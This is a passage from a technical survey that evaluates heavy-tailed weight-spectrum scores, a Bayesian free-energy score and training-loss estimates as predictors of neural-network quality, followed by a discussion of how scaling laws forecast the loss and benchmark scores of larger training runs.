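The cut-off makes the largest eigenvalues rarer than a power law would. This version was more robust for models trained with poor settings, whose spectra often had no clear power-law region. Yang and colleagues started the tail at the peak of the spectrum, which was faster and gave more stable results than searching for the best starting point.

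Martin and Hinrichs say that for transformers and other large models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which measures how badly the power law fits, often indicates quality better than alpha does. A practitioner can choose from alpha, weighted alpha, the exponents of other curves and the quality of each fit, so it is especially important to settle on one before seeing any test results. Mason-Williams and colleagues reject such scores altogether in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*.

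### A score from the last layer

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) takes a different, Bayesian approach. Mahoney is a co-author, and the first author is Joseph Wilson, not the Andrew Gordon Wilson who defends compression bounds.

A network's last layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs, called *features*, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce one output per category. If we keep the features fixed and draw new last-layer weights at random from a Gaussian prior, the average probability that these weights assign to the training labels is the *marginal likelihood*. It is high when the features allow many ordinary settings of the last layer to fit the labels. Its negative logarithm is the *Bayes free energy*, and a lower value should mean better features.

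Calculating this normally requires the features of every training example. Wilson and colleagues avoid that by making four assumptions:

- The last layer performs a regression with squared loss.
- The network fits its training targets exactly.
- The last layer's weights are the smallest that achieve this fit.
- The features vary in only as many independent directions as there are outputs.

Under these assumptions, the last layer's weights contain everything the formula needs to know about the features. The remaining terms depend only on the training data, so they cancel when comparing models trained on the same dataset. For $k$ outputs, let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. The score is

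$$F = \frac{c}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i - \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^k\ln\lambda_i + \frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{c}$$

The constant $c$ reflects how small the prior expects the weights to be. To compare finished models, Wilson and colleagues set it to the value that minimises $F$, which is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue. The formula then becomes

$$F = \frac{1+\ln 2\pi}{2} + \frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda_i}$$

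The score therefore measures how uneven the eigenvalues are. If a last layer had the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8, the arithmetic mean would be 3.3, the geometric mean 2.49 and the score 1.42 + 0.14 = 1.56. Five equal eigenvalues would give 1.42, the lowest possible score. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 would not change the score.

### Free energy and heavy tails

A score that favours equal eigenvalues is hard to reconcile with a theory that favours heavy tails. Suppose a layer's entire spectrum followed a pure power law. The two means would then give

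$$F = 1.42 + \frac12\left[\ln\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha-2} - \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The second term is 0.04 when alpha is 4, 0.10 when it is 3 and 0.22 when it is 2.5, and it grows without limit as alpha approaches 2. Martin and Hinrichs call an alpha of 2 ideal, but it would be the worst possible value by this score. Real spectra follow a power law only in the tail, so the disagreement may be smaller in practice.

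Wilson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic family of spectra, the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. It has two parameters, $\kappa$ and $\beta$, whose ratio largely determines the average eigenvalue. For a given $\kappa$ there is one best ratio, and at that ratio the free energy keeps falling as $\kappa$ increases. In the limit, the spectrum becomes that of random, untrained weights. Such weights could not fit a complex training set, so they interpret the result to mean that, among spectra that do fit the data, the one closest to random is preferable. On this view, a heavy tail is a side effect of fitting the data, and better models fit the data with less of it.

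### How well the free-energy score ranks models

Wilson and colleagues computed the score for pretrained ImageNet classifiers from the torchvision library. Its rank correlation (Spearman's rho) with accuracy was −0.71, where −1 would mean that a lower score always went with higher accuracy. For six Pythia language models, the correlation with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was −0.66. For six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion weights, the correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.77.

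The ImageNet figure leaves out vision transformers and models that apply dropout just before the last layer. The score did not work for either group. Dropout in that position may prevent the correlations that the score relies on. The next table compares the free-energy score with the two versions of alpha on all the groups.

| ImageNet models | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
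| Older weights for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current weights, without the two excluded groups | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Weighted alpha did well on the older weights, which the 2021 study used. On the current weights its correlation has the wrong sign, so more accurate models tend to have higher values. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since optimised the weights so heavily that the old pattern no longer holds. The free-energy score has the right sign on the current weights but the wrong sign on the older ones, partly because VGG networks use dropout. No score in the table ranks all four groups correctly, and a user would need to know the architecture before choosing one.

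The correlations for language models are weaker evidence than they appear. With only six models, a random ordering would give a correlation of −0.66 or lower about 9% of the time, and −0.77 or lower about 5% of the time. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, but the comparison does not test whether the number of weights alone would predict accuracy as well.

The derivation also applies poorly to language models, because they do not fit their training text exactly and have far more outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary, than features. With more outputs than features, $W^\top W$ has eigenvalues of zero and the formula fails. Wilson and colleagues use the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ instead, but say that this version does not immediately allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features. The Pythia and Qwen3.5 comparisons include such models.

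### Following a training run

The most striking correlations come from tracking single networks during training. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories. After the networks had fitted the training data, the score's correlation with test loss was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. They computed the score from the last layer for CIFAR-100 and from an earlier convolutional layer for CIFAR-10.

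For these runs, however, they set the constant $c$ to 1 divided by the average eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test loss. This choice builds in much of the agreement. If the shape of the spectrum stays the same and the average eigenvalue $a$ changes, the score varies as

$$\frac{c\,a}{2} - \frac{\ln a}{2}$$

which is lowest when $a = 1/c$. Setting $c$ from the best epoch therefore places the minimum at that epoch. In these runs $\kappa$ stayed roughly constant while the average eigenvalue changed, so the score had to turn at about the right time. When Wilson and colleagues recalculated $c$ at every epoch, without using test data, the correlation for image classifiers was very poor.

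They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels. Their heavy-tailed family of spectra fitted this network very well too, although the shuffled labels gave it no real rule to learn. After the network had memorised the labels, the score again followed the test loss, with a correlation of 0.82, but it again used a single fixed value of $c$.

For the language models Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the correlations during training were 0.99 and 0.97, and both ways of setting $c$ worked. This result is more usable but easier to obtain, because any quantity that falls steadily along with the test loss will correlate strongly with it. The choice of layer also matters, since most of the matrices that direct attention in Pythia-12B correlated strongly in the wrong direction.

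Wilson and colleagues call predicting $c$ in advance an important task for future work. They hope it would let an engineer stop training an image classifier before it overfits. For now, finding the right value of $c$ requires the labelled test data that the score was supposed to replace.

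## Controlled tests of weight-based scores

Published models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation between alpha and accuracy among them could come from something that affects both, such as depth. Researchers can check this with controlled experiments, in which they change the weights or the training and see whether alpha and accuracy still move together.

Mason-Williams and colleagues published a long series of such experiments in 2026. They begin with the rescaling argument described earlier, which rules out norms and weighted alpha as measures of a single layer's quality. Laurent Dinh and others used the same argument against sharpness measures in 2017, and researchers responded with measures that rescaling does not affect. Rescaling does not affect alpha either, so testing it requires a more drastic change to the weights.

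### Resetting one layer at a time

In some trained networks, resetting a layer to random values reduces accuracy only a little. Mason-Williams and colleagues use two kinds of reset. *Re-initialisation* restores the values the layer had before training, and *re-randomisation* draws new values from the same distribution. They argue that if a reset hardly changes the network's answers, a score that measures quality should hardly change either.

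The experiment used 100 networks with five hidden layers, trained on the MNIST digits. Test accuracy averaged 96.8%, and every layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the range of 2 to 6 that Martin and Hinrichs expect in good models. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after resetting one layer.

| Layer | Re-initialisation | Re-randomisation |
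|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

After either kind of reset, alpha varied widely and was often far above 6. Its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.05.

A correlation near zero was almost inevitable because both kinds of reset use values from the same distribution, so a reset layer's spectrum holds no information about which kind was used. Yet in the middle layers, restoring the original starting weights lowers accuracy by a point or two, while using new random values removes nearly all of it. The difference depends on how well the reset layer fits the layers around it. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the new random values the signs of the original starting weights, the network recovered some of its accuracy, which suggests that the trained network still relied on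 those signs.

The resets also preserve the network's function only roughly. Even the mildest one, in layer 4, raised the error rate from 3.2% to 4.6%.

Some resets of larger, published models did much less damage. The researchers drew new random values ten times for each layer of the first four models in the next table, and once for each layer of Pythia-1B. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. "Attention input" is the matrix that produces a transformer layer's queries, keys and values.

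| Model | Original accuracy | Type of layer reset | Accuracy after reset | Average alpha after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | downsampling | 15.8% | 6.8 |
| Vision transformer | 79.1% | attention input | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | attention input | 36.5% | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | attention input | 43.6% | 22.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | attention input | 41.6% | 33.6 |

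The average rank correlation between alpha and accuracy was again close to zero, from −0.13 for GPT-2 Large to 0.01 for ResNet34. A few types of layer had much stronger correlations, such as −0.82 and 0.63, but the signs were inconsistent and the −0.82 came from only ten draws. These correlations compare random layers with other random layers, where alpha varies mostly by chance, so we can learn little from them about trained layers.

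The last two columns are better evidence. Replacing a trained attention matrix in GPT-2 Large with random numbers raised its alpha to about 23 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. A model can therefore work well without a healthy alpha in every layer.

An alpha in the healthy range of 2 to 6 also does not prove that a layer has learned anything. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 random layers of 512 by 512 weights, and 16.6% of them had an alpha in that range. For layers of 768 by 768, the share was 8.0%.

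### What a reset can refute

Training would not produce a network with one randomised layer. A defender of alpha could say that a value of 23 is correct because the layer is random, and that the network did not need that layer. On this reading, alpha measures how much structure a layer has learned rather than how much the network depends on that layer.

Averaging alpha over a model's layers also reduces the effect of a change in any one layer. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) leave out any layer with an alpha of 8 or more because, in their view, the power law fits it badly or the layer looks random. Suppose a model has 50 layers, each with an alpha of 4, and a reset raises one to 20. The average rises only to 4.3, or stays at 4 under their rule.

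The resets are therefore strong evidence against using alpha to decide which layers matter, but weak evidence against using its average to compare whole models.

### Training with a chosen spectrum

Another set of experiments tests the average more directly. Any weight matrix can be factored as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues in the weight spectrum, and $U$ and $V$ contain the corresponding directions. Alpha depends only on $\Sigma$.

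Mason-Williams and colleagues chose singular values that gave every layer an alpha in one of three ranges: 2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20. They fixed these values and trained only the directions, using ten networks per range. The three groups performed alike on MNIST, and the networks with the highest alphas reached 90.2% accuracy, so training can reach 90% without a healthy alpha. But ordinary training had reached 96.8%. Fixing the singular values lowered accuracy in all three groups, so the experiment cannot show whether alpha matters for the last few points.

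A related experiment is more convincing. It set every singular value to 1 at the start and then trained different parts of the matrices.

| Parts trained | Test accuracy | Average alpha at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| Directions only | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| Both | 97.5% | 34.5 |

The very large alpha in the second row arises only because equal singular values have no tail. The third row matters most because its networks, which had no layer randomised after training, did at least as well as the ordinary ones, yet their average alpha was far outside the recommended range.

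Within that run, however, alpha moved in the direction the theory predicts, falling from 249 after the first pass through the data to 34.5 at the end, while accuracy rose from 90.1% to 97.5%. The final value seems to depend heavily on the starting value. Networks with standard random starting weights ended with an alpha between 2 and 6, and those that started well above 6 generally ended higher. Networks that started between 1 and 3 failed to learn. A fixed healthy range for alpha may therefore partly reflect the usual choice of starting weights, although all these results come from one small network design on an easy task.

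### A trend that reverses within groups

Alpha's record looks better but more complicated in data from a 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The organisers released about 150 trained image classifiers and asked for measures that predict generalisation. Martin and Mahoney split the classifiers into groups of equal depth, in which training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay varied. They found a *Simpson's paradox*, a trend that holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined.

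Six invented networks show how this can happen:

| Layers | Alpha | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 84% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 82% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 94% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 92% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 90% |

Among networks of the same depth, a lower alpha always goes with higher accuracy, so Kendall's $\tau$ is −1 in both groups. But the deeper networks have both higher alphas and higher accuracy. Nine of the 15 pairs compare different depths, and in those the network with the higher alpha is more accurate, which gives a pooled $\tau$ of (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Someone who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that a higher alpha goes with higher accuracy.

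The next table gives $\tau$ between three scores and test accuracy. A lower score should mean a better network, so a successful score has a negative $\tau$. The spectral norm is averaged over the layers on a logarithmic scale.

| Networks | Layers | Alpha | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| House numbers | 10 | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.38 |
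| House numbers, one batch size | 10 | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| House numbers | 13 | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, average of six groups | 4 to 9 | −0.41 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

When Martin and Mahoney pooled the house-number networks, the trends for alpha and the spectral norm both reversed. They conclude that the size of the weights reflects large changes such as depth, while the shape of the spectrum reflects finer changes in training. They think weighted alpha succeeds with published models because it combines the two.

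Their own figures support only part of this. Weighted alpha removes the paradox for the house-number networks, but for CIFAR-10 its correlation with test accuracy is close to zero or slightly positive in five groups and 0.70 in the sixth, where it ranks the networks mostly backwards. Plain alpha's correlation has the right sign in all ten groups, and on average plain alpha tracks test accuracy more closely than training accuracy does. But several settings vary within each group, so these correlations cannot show whether alpha would work when only one setting, such as dropout, changes.

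### Label noise and training settings

*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) compares bad labels and poor training settings as causes of low accuracy. In the first experiment, Loftus replaced between 0% and 100% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, in steps of five percentage points, and trained three small networks at each level. In the second, Loftus kept the labels clean and tested 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay.

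The table shows how much of the variation in test accuracy each score explained (R²), when Loftus predicted each case from all the others.

| Score | Label noise | Training settings and size |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of the second layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the second layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

*Effective rank* measures how evenly a layer's eigenvalues share the total. In this network, alpha detects label noise very well but is a poor guide to the other choices, for which the size of the weights works slightly better.

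Memorising random labels changes the weights in many more directions than learning a rule does. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay beyond the range expected of random weights when the network was trained on true labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on shuffled ones. Because the change was spread so widely, the tail of the eigenvalue distribution was lighter with shuffled labels, and alpha was 3.5 instead of 2.1. Martin and Hinrichs warn that noisy labels can instead make alpha misleadingly small, so an engineer would need to check whether alpha rises or falls.

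Loftus also calibrated a noise detector on artificial errors and applied it to CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with mistakes by human annotators. The detector detected the 9% noise with an error of 3%. But calibration requires training the same architecture at several known noise levels, which someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot do. The best layer also differed between architectures, and in a ResNet-18 effective rank predicted accuracy better than alpha.

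The second experiment seems to contradict the contest, where alpha did track the effects of training settings, but Loftus's 180 combinations mix three depths and four widths. Pooling different depths hid the trend in the house-number networks, so comparing scores within each depth would be fairer. The accuracies also ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6%, which makes any ranking harder.

### Healthier spectra in a worse model

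Architecture can change alpha even when size stays the same. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) studied GPT-2-style transformers, which normally use LayerNorm to keep the values inside the network on a steady scale. Verma replaced LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh, a function that squeezes every value into a limited range.

In the largest models, with 3.78 billion weights and 118 million tokens of training text, validation loss was 27.9% worse with the replacement. The average alpha fell from 5.44 to 4.04, and the share of layers with a power-law tail rose from 63% to 92%, changes that are usually interpreted as an improvement. With three runs of each design, the difference in loss just misses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.078$).

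The mismatch recurs across Verma's experiments, so it is unlikely to be an accident. Verma computed alpha for ten combinations of model size and data, and Dynamic Tanh lowered it in nine. But Dynamic Tanh improved the loss in only five of the 15 combinations trained, so alpha improved while the model got worse in at least four of those nine cases. Verma's explanation is that bounded activity imposes structure on the weights whether or not the network has learned anything useful.

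All these models were trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, far fewer than in a normal pretraining run. The result is a reason for caution when using alpha to compare architectures, but it doesn't show how alpha behaves when the architecture stays fixed.

### Spectra and privacy

The weights may also carry information about a model's vulnerability to *membership inference attacks*, as well as its accuracy. In these attacks, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in its training data. The strongest attacks involve training dozens of similar models for comparison, so an organisation that must check many models before releasing them would benefit from a warning sign that needs little computation.

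In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) attacked 44 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 44 trained on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables. The table shows rank correlations with the attack's overall success.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 |

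*Stable rank* is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8, it is 16.5/8, or about 2.1. Stable rank was a better predictor than the generalisation gap on both datasets, while alpha was inconsistent.

Stable rank may be little more than a measure of size here. Larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank, the networks ranged from 512 to 4,096 units per layer, and Preen and Smith say that stable rank appears to act mainly as a proxy for capacity. Comparing it with the number of weights would show whether the spectrum adds any information beyond size. Stable rank is also much less closely correlated with the success of attacks that are allowed very few false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the correlation was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Volkert.

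### Errors in fitting the tail

Some of alpha's inconsistency comes from the way software estimates it. The estimate assumes that a layer's spectrum follows a power law, but real spectra rarely provide clear evidence of one. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared a power law with a lognormal, another long-tailed distribution, in 345 layers of five pretrained models. The lognormal fitted significantly better in 20 layers and the power law in none. In the other 325, neither fitted significantly better.

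Alpha can still indicate how heavy a tail is when the tail does not follow a power law, but its value then depends more on where the fit begins. For one typical network, Loftus obtained values from 1.47 to 1.87 by changing the share of eigenvalues counted as the tail. Martin and Mahoney show a layer from the contest whose tail ends so abruptly that fits from many starting points are about equally bad. They recommend looking at a plot of the spectrum as well as the fitted alpha.

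Estimating alpha from too few eigenvalues causes a similar problem. In the experiments with chosen starting spectra, many estimates used fewer than 50 tail eigenvalues. When Mason-Williams and colleagues required at least 50 in every layer except the small final one, the relationship between starting and final alpha became much clearer.

### Errors from matrix shape

The shape of a matrix affects alpha even before training. As the earlier example of random weights showed, the eigenvalues of an elongated matrix lie closer together than those of a square one. The narrower spread looks like a lighter tail, so the elongated matrix gets a higher alpha.

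*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction called FARMS. It cuts each weight matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, computes each block's eigenvalues and fits a single power law to all of them together. Convolutional layers need an extra averaging step. In freshly initialised ResNet-34 and VGG-19 networks, the standard method gave some layers a much higher alpha than others, as if they were less well trained. With FARMS, the values were nearly equal, as they should be before training.

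The bias can reduce a trained network's accuracy. One training method gives layers with a high alpha a larger learning rate. A VGG-19 trained with this method on CIFAR-100 reached 73.2% accuracy when the method used the standard alpha for every layer, and 74.2% when it left out elongated layers and others with few eigenvalues. With FARMS, including those layers no longer reduced accuracy.

The correction adds two adjustable constants, the size and number of the blocks. Hu and colleagues used it to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B, then measured the pruned model's perplexity (lower is better). The best setting gave 79.4, compared with 96.0 for the uncorrected alpha, but some settings with small blocks gave no improvement. These experiments test alpha as a guide to treating the layers of one network, not whether the corrected version ranks finished models better.

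### Comparisons with some support

The case for alpha is strongest when the candidate models share an architecture, depth and starting method, and differ only in their training. Results from the contest groups and from Yang and colleagues' translation models support this use.

| Comparison | Score to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different training settings | Alpha | The correlation is weak in some groups |
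| Same design and settings, different label noise | Alpha of one layer | Calibration requires new training runs |
| Same family, different depths | Weighted alpha | It may rank current models backwards |
| Different architectures | None | The design itself changes the spectrum |
| Importance of layers within a model | None | A random layer may be harmless |

Within the first row, an engineer can use alpha to decide which networks to test first, but should not rule out a network on alpha alone, because even in that row the network with the lowest alpha is not reliably the best. For the last row, resetting each layer and counting the changed answers is a more direct test.

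## Judging a pretraining run and choosing a checkpoint

An engineer pretraining a language model rarely needs a score computed from its weights, because the training loss already estimates the test loss. It does so because the model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times, whereas small image classifiers see the same pictures hundreds of times.

### Training loss as a test estimate

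Each training step computes the model's loss on a batch of text and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the batch is a random sample of text that the model has never seen, the current weights do not depend on it. The batch is then a small held-out set, and its loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of test loss on the same distribution. For a batch of 1,000 documents whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the standard error of this estimate is $0.3/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.01 nats.

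Because the generalisation gap is close to zero in a single pass, even a perfect bound on it would tell the engineer almost nothing.

Averaging the loss over many batches reduces the noise but includes losses from older, worse versions of the model. Excess loss is the loss above the best achievable. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) shows that the expected excess loss before each update, averaged over the first $n$ examples, equals the expected excess test loss averaged over all sample sizes up to $n$. A running average from the start of training therefore makes an improving model look worse than it is, so an average over recent batches is better.

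When training makes many passes over the data, training loss stops tracking test loss. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 runs in which the first pass was 0.5% of training. The runs with small batches had the highest training loss and the lowest test loss. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the runs ranked in nearly the same order on both losses.

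A high learning rate also keeps the weights jumping around, which raises the loss and hides some of the progress, so two runs are only comparable at similar points in their learning-rate schedules. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, dealt with this while training a model with 8 billion weights. For the first 200,000 steps, it lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000, measured the model, and raised the rate again.

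### Where the estimate fails

Repeated data are no longer held out, because the model has already trained on them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million weights trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Validation loss fell during the first repeats but began to rise after enough passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay reduced overfitting from repeated data by about 70%.

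Duplicates can cause the same problem in a run that officially uses each document once. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that removing exact copies is not enough. As models become more capable, two documents with the same meaning change the weights in increasingly similar ways, and so act more like copies. Training on a limited pool of unique documents hurt small models slightly and larger ones much more, so a forecast based on small models can miss the damage to a larger one.

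*A different target distribution* needs its own test set, even if the training loss perfectly estimates loss on the training distribution. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 models and found that performance on academic subjects became more equal with scale, while differences between regional dialects of English changed depending on the number of speakers. Average loss does not show these changes. The pretraining objective can also differ too much from the eventual task for the loss to be a good guide to performance. For the satellite-image models in *TESSERA v2* (2026), the rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance on 15 mapping and measurement tasks was only −0.16 across 395 runs.

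Changing the mixture of training text also changes the loss. If engineers add more computer code halfway through, the loss may fall simply because code is easier to predict. Measuring loss on a fixed held-out set for each important kind of text avoids this confusion and takes little extra work.

### Forecasting the loss of a larger run

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to small runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one from its number of weights $N$ and training tokens $D$. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others published a law in which the effects of $N$ and $D$ depend on each other. The 2022 Chinchilla law replaced it with two separate terms:

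$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted exponents, unrelated to the alpha of a weight spectrum, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, restore the interaction with one more exponent:

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)^k + E$$

With $k=1$ this is the Chinchilla law. The best $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the paper's two main sets of runs.

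The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the architecture, data mixture and training recipe.
2. Train small models with several values of $N$ and $D$, tune their settings, and record each final loss after lowering the learning rate.
3. Set aside the largest runs and fit the constants to the others. Videau and colleagues minimise the error in the logarithm of the loss, using a penalty that limits the influence of outliers.
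4. Predict the runs set aside. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether the errors follow a pattern, which would mean that the formula is missing something.
5. Refit to all the runs and calculate the loss for the planned $N$ and $D$.

In step 2, the ratio of tokens to weights has to vary. Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per weight and $\alpha=\beta$. The Chinchilla law then becomes

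$$L = \frac{A + B/20^\alpha}{N^\alpha} + E$$

and the runs reveal only the combined numerator, not $A$ and $B$ separately. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines this problem for several scaling laws. A forecast at the same ratio may still be good, but one at 200 tokens per weight has little support.

The next table applies the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to their own runs.

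| | Chinchilla law | Law with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $\alpha$ | 500, 0.34 | 5.3 million, 0.73 |
| $B$, $\beta$ | 710, 0.31 | 7.1 million, 0.63 |
| $k$, $E$ | 1, 1.75 | 0.31, 1.14 |
| Loss at 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Loss at 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | 2.17 | 2.07 |

For the larger model, the two fractions in the law with interaction are 0.27 and 0.54, which add up to 0.80 before they are rounded. Raising that sum to the power 0.31 gives 0.93, and adding 1.14 gives 2.07.

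The laws' predictions agree within the range of the small runs but differ by about 5% at the larger size. On three held-out runs of roughly this size, the Chinchilla law was wrong by 5.2% on average and the law with interaction by 0.7%. The Chinchilla law had still explained 99.2% of the variation within the fitted range, so a good fit there does not guarantee a good forecast. The extra exponent helped much less on another dataset, where the average errors on the farthest runs were 2.5% without it and 2.3% with it.

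The fitted floor $E$ is not a reliable estimate of the lowest possible loss. It is 1.75 in one column and 1.14 in the other, although both laws describe the same runs. No run in the study is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data are consistent with either a high floor or a slow decline towards a lower one.

Marin's *About Delphi* describes a public test of such a forecast. Before training a model with 25 billion weights on about 600 billion tokens, the team published a predicted loss that was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Marin says the forecast used 1/300 of the final run's compute. However, that figure matches the compute of the largest small run alone, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) counts 81 small runs, so together they used considerably more.

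*Meta Models* (2026) reports that its forecasts for seven larger runs were off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149. In *Predict before you train* (2026), particle physicists forecast results for five models with errors of at most 0.66%, although the largest model used over 100 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

### The cost of a reliable forecast

Small runs give a reliable scaling law only after extensive tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They found no law when they tried four randomly chosen combinations of training settings at each size. They could see one with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256.

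Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time. At 134 million weights, 28.1% of settings came that close, and four tries would all miss 27% of the time. The extensive search is practical because small runs use so little compute. If data grow in proportion to weights, one run with a billion weights uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million.

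Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from its data. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on different samples of runs, the estimates of $E$ varied widely. Such differences can change which of two designs looks better. In one example, the post-norm transformer design eventually overtook pre-norm if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The usual error bars don't solve the problem, because they are valid only if the formula is correct. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that standard confidence intervals were too narrow beyond the fitted range of compute.

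Repeated data need a different formula. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separates the total number of examples seen, $T$, from the number of unique ones, $D$:

$$L = E + (L_0-E)\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^\alpha} + \frac{b}{T^\beta} + \frac{c\,N^\gamma}{D^\delta}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of an uninformed guess. The last term penalises a model that is large relative to its unique data. But with $N$ and $D$ fixed, raising $T$ always lowers the predicted loss, so this formula cannot reproduce the rise in loss after too many passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* instead adds a penalty for repetition, so its law can predict a point after which more passes increase the loss.

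### Forecasting benchmark scores

Most users care about benchmark scores more than loss, and these are harder to forecast. A common method assumes that a score $y$ depends on the validation loss $L$ through

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores improved predictably with scale on 46 tasks from an earlier study, whose models had up to 6.9 billion weights. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

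The choice of validation text also mattered. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better than models trained on C4 when compared by loss on C4 text, but worse when compared by loss on computer code. Details of the test can matter too. CommonsenseQA scores rose steadily in one study but fluctuated in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

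The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and fairly small models, some of which were probably too weak to show any trend on hard tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report better results from a more uniform set of runs. They kept the ratio of tokens to weights fixed, trained models with up to 17 billion weights, and found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks.

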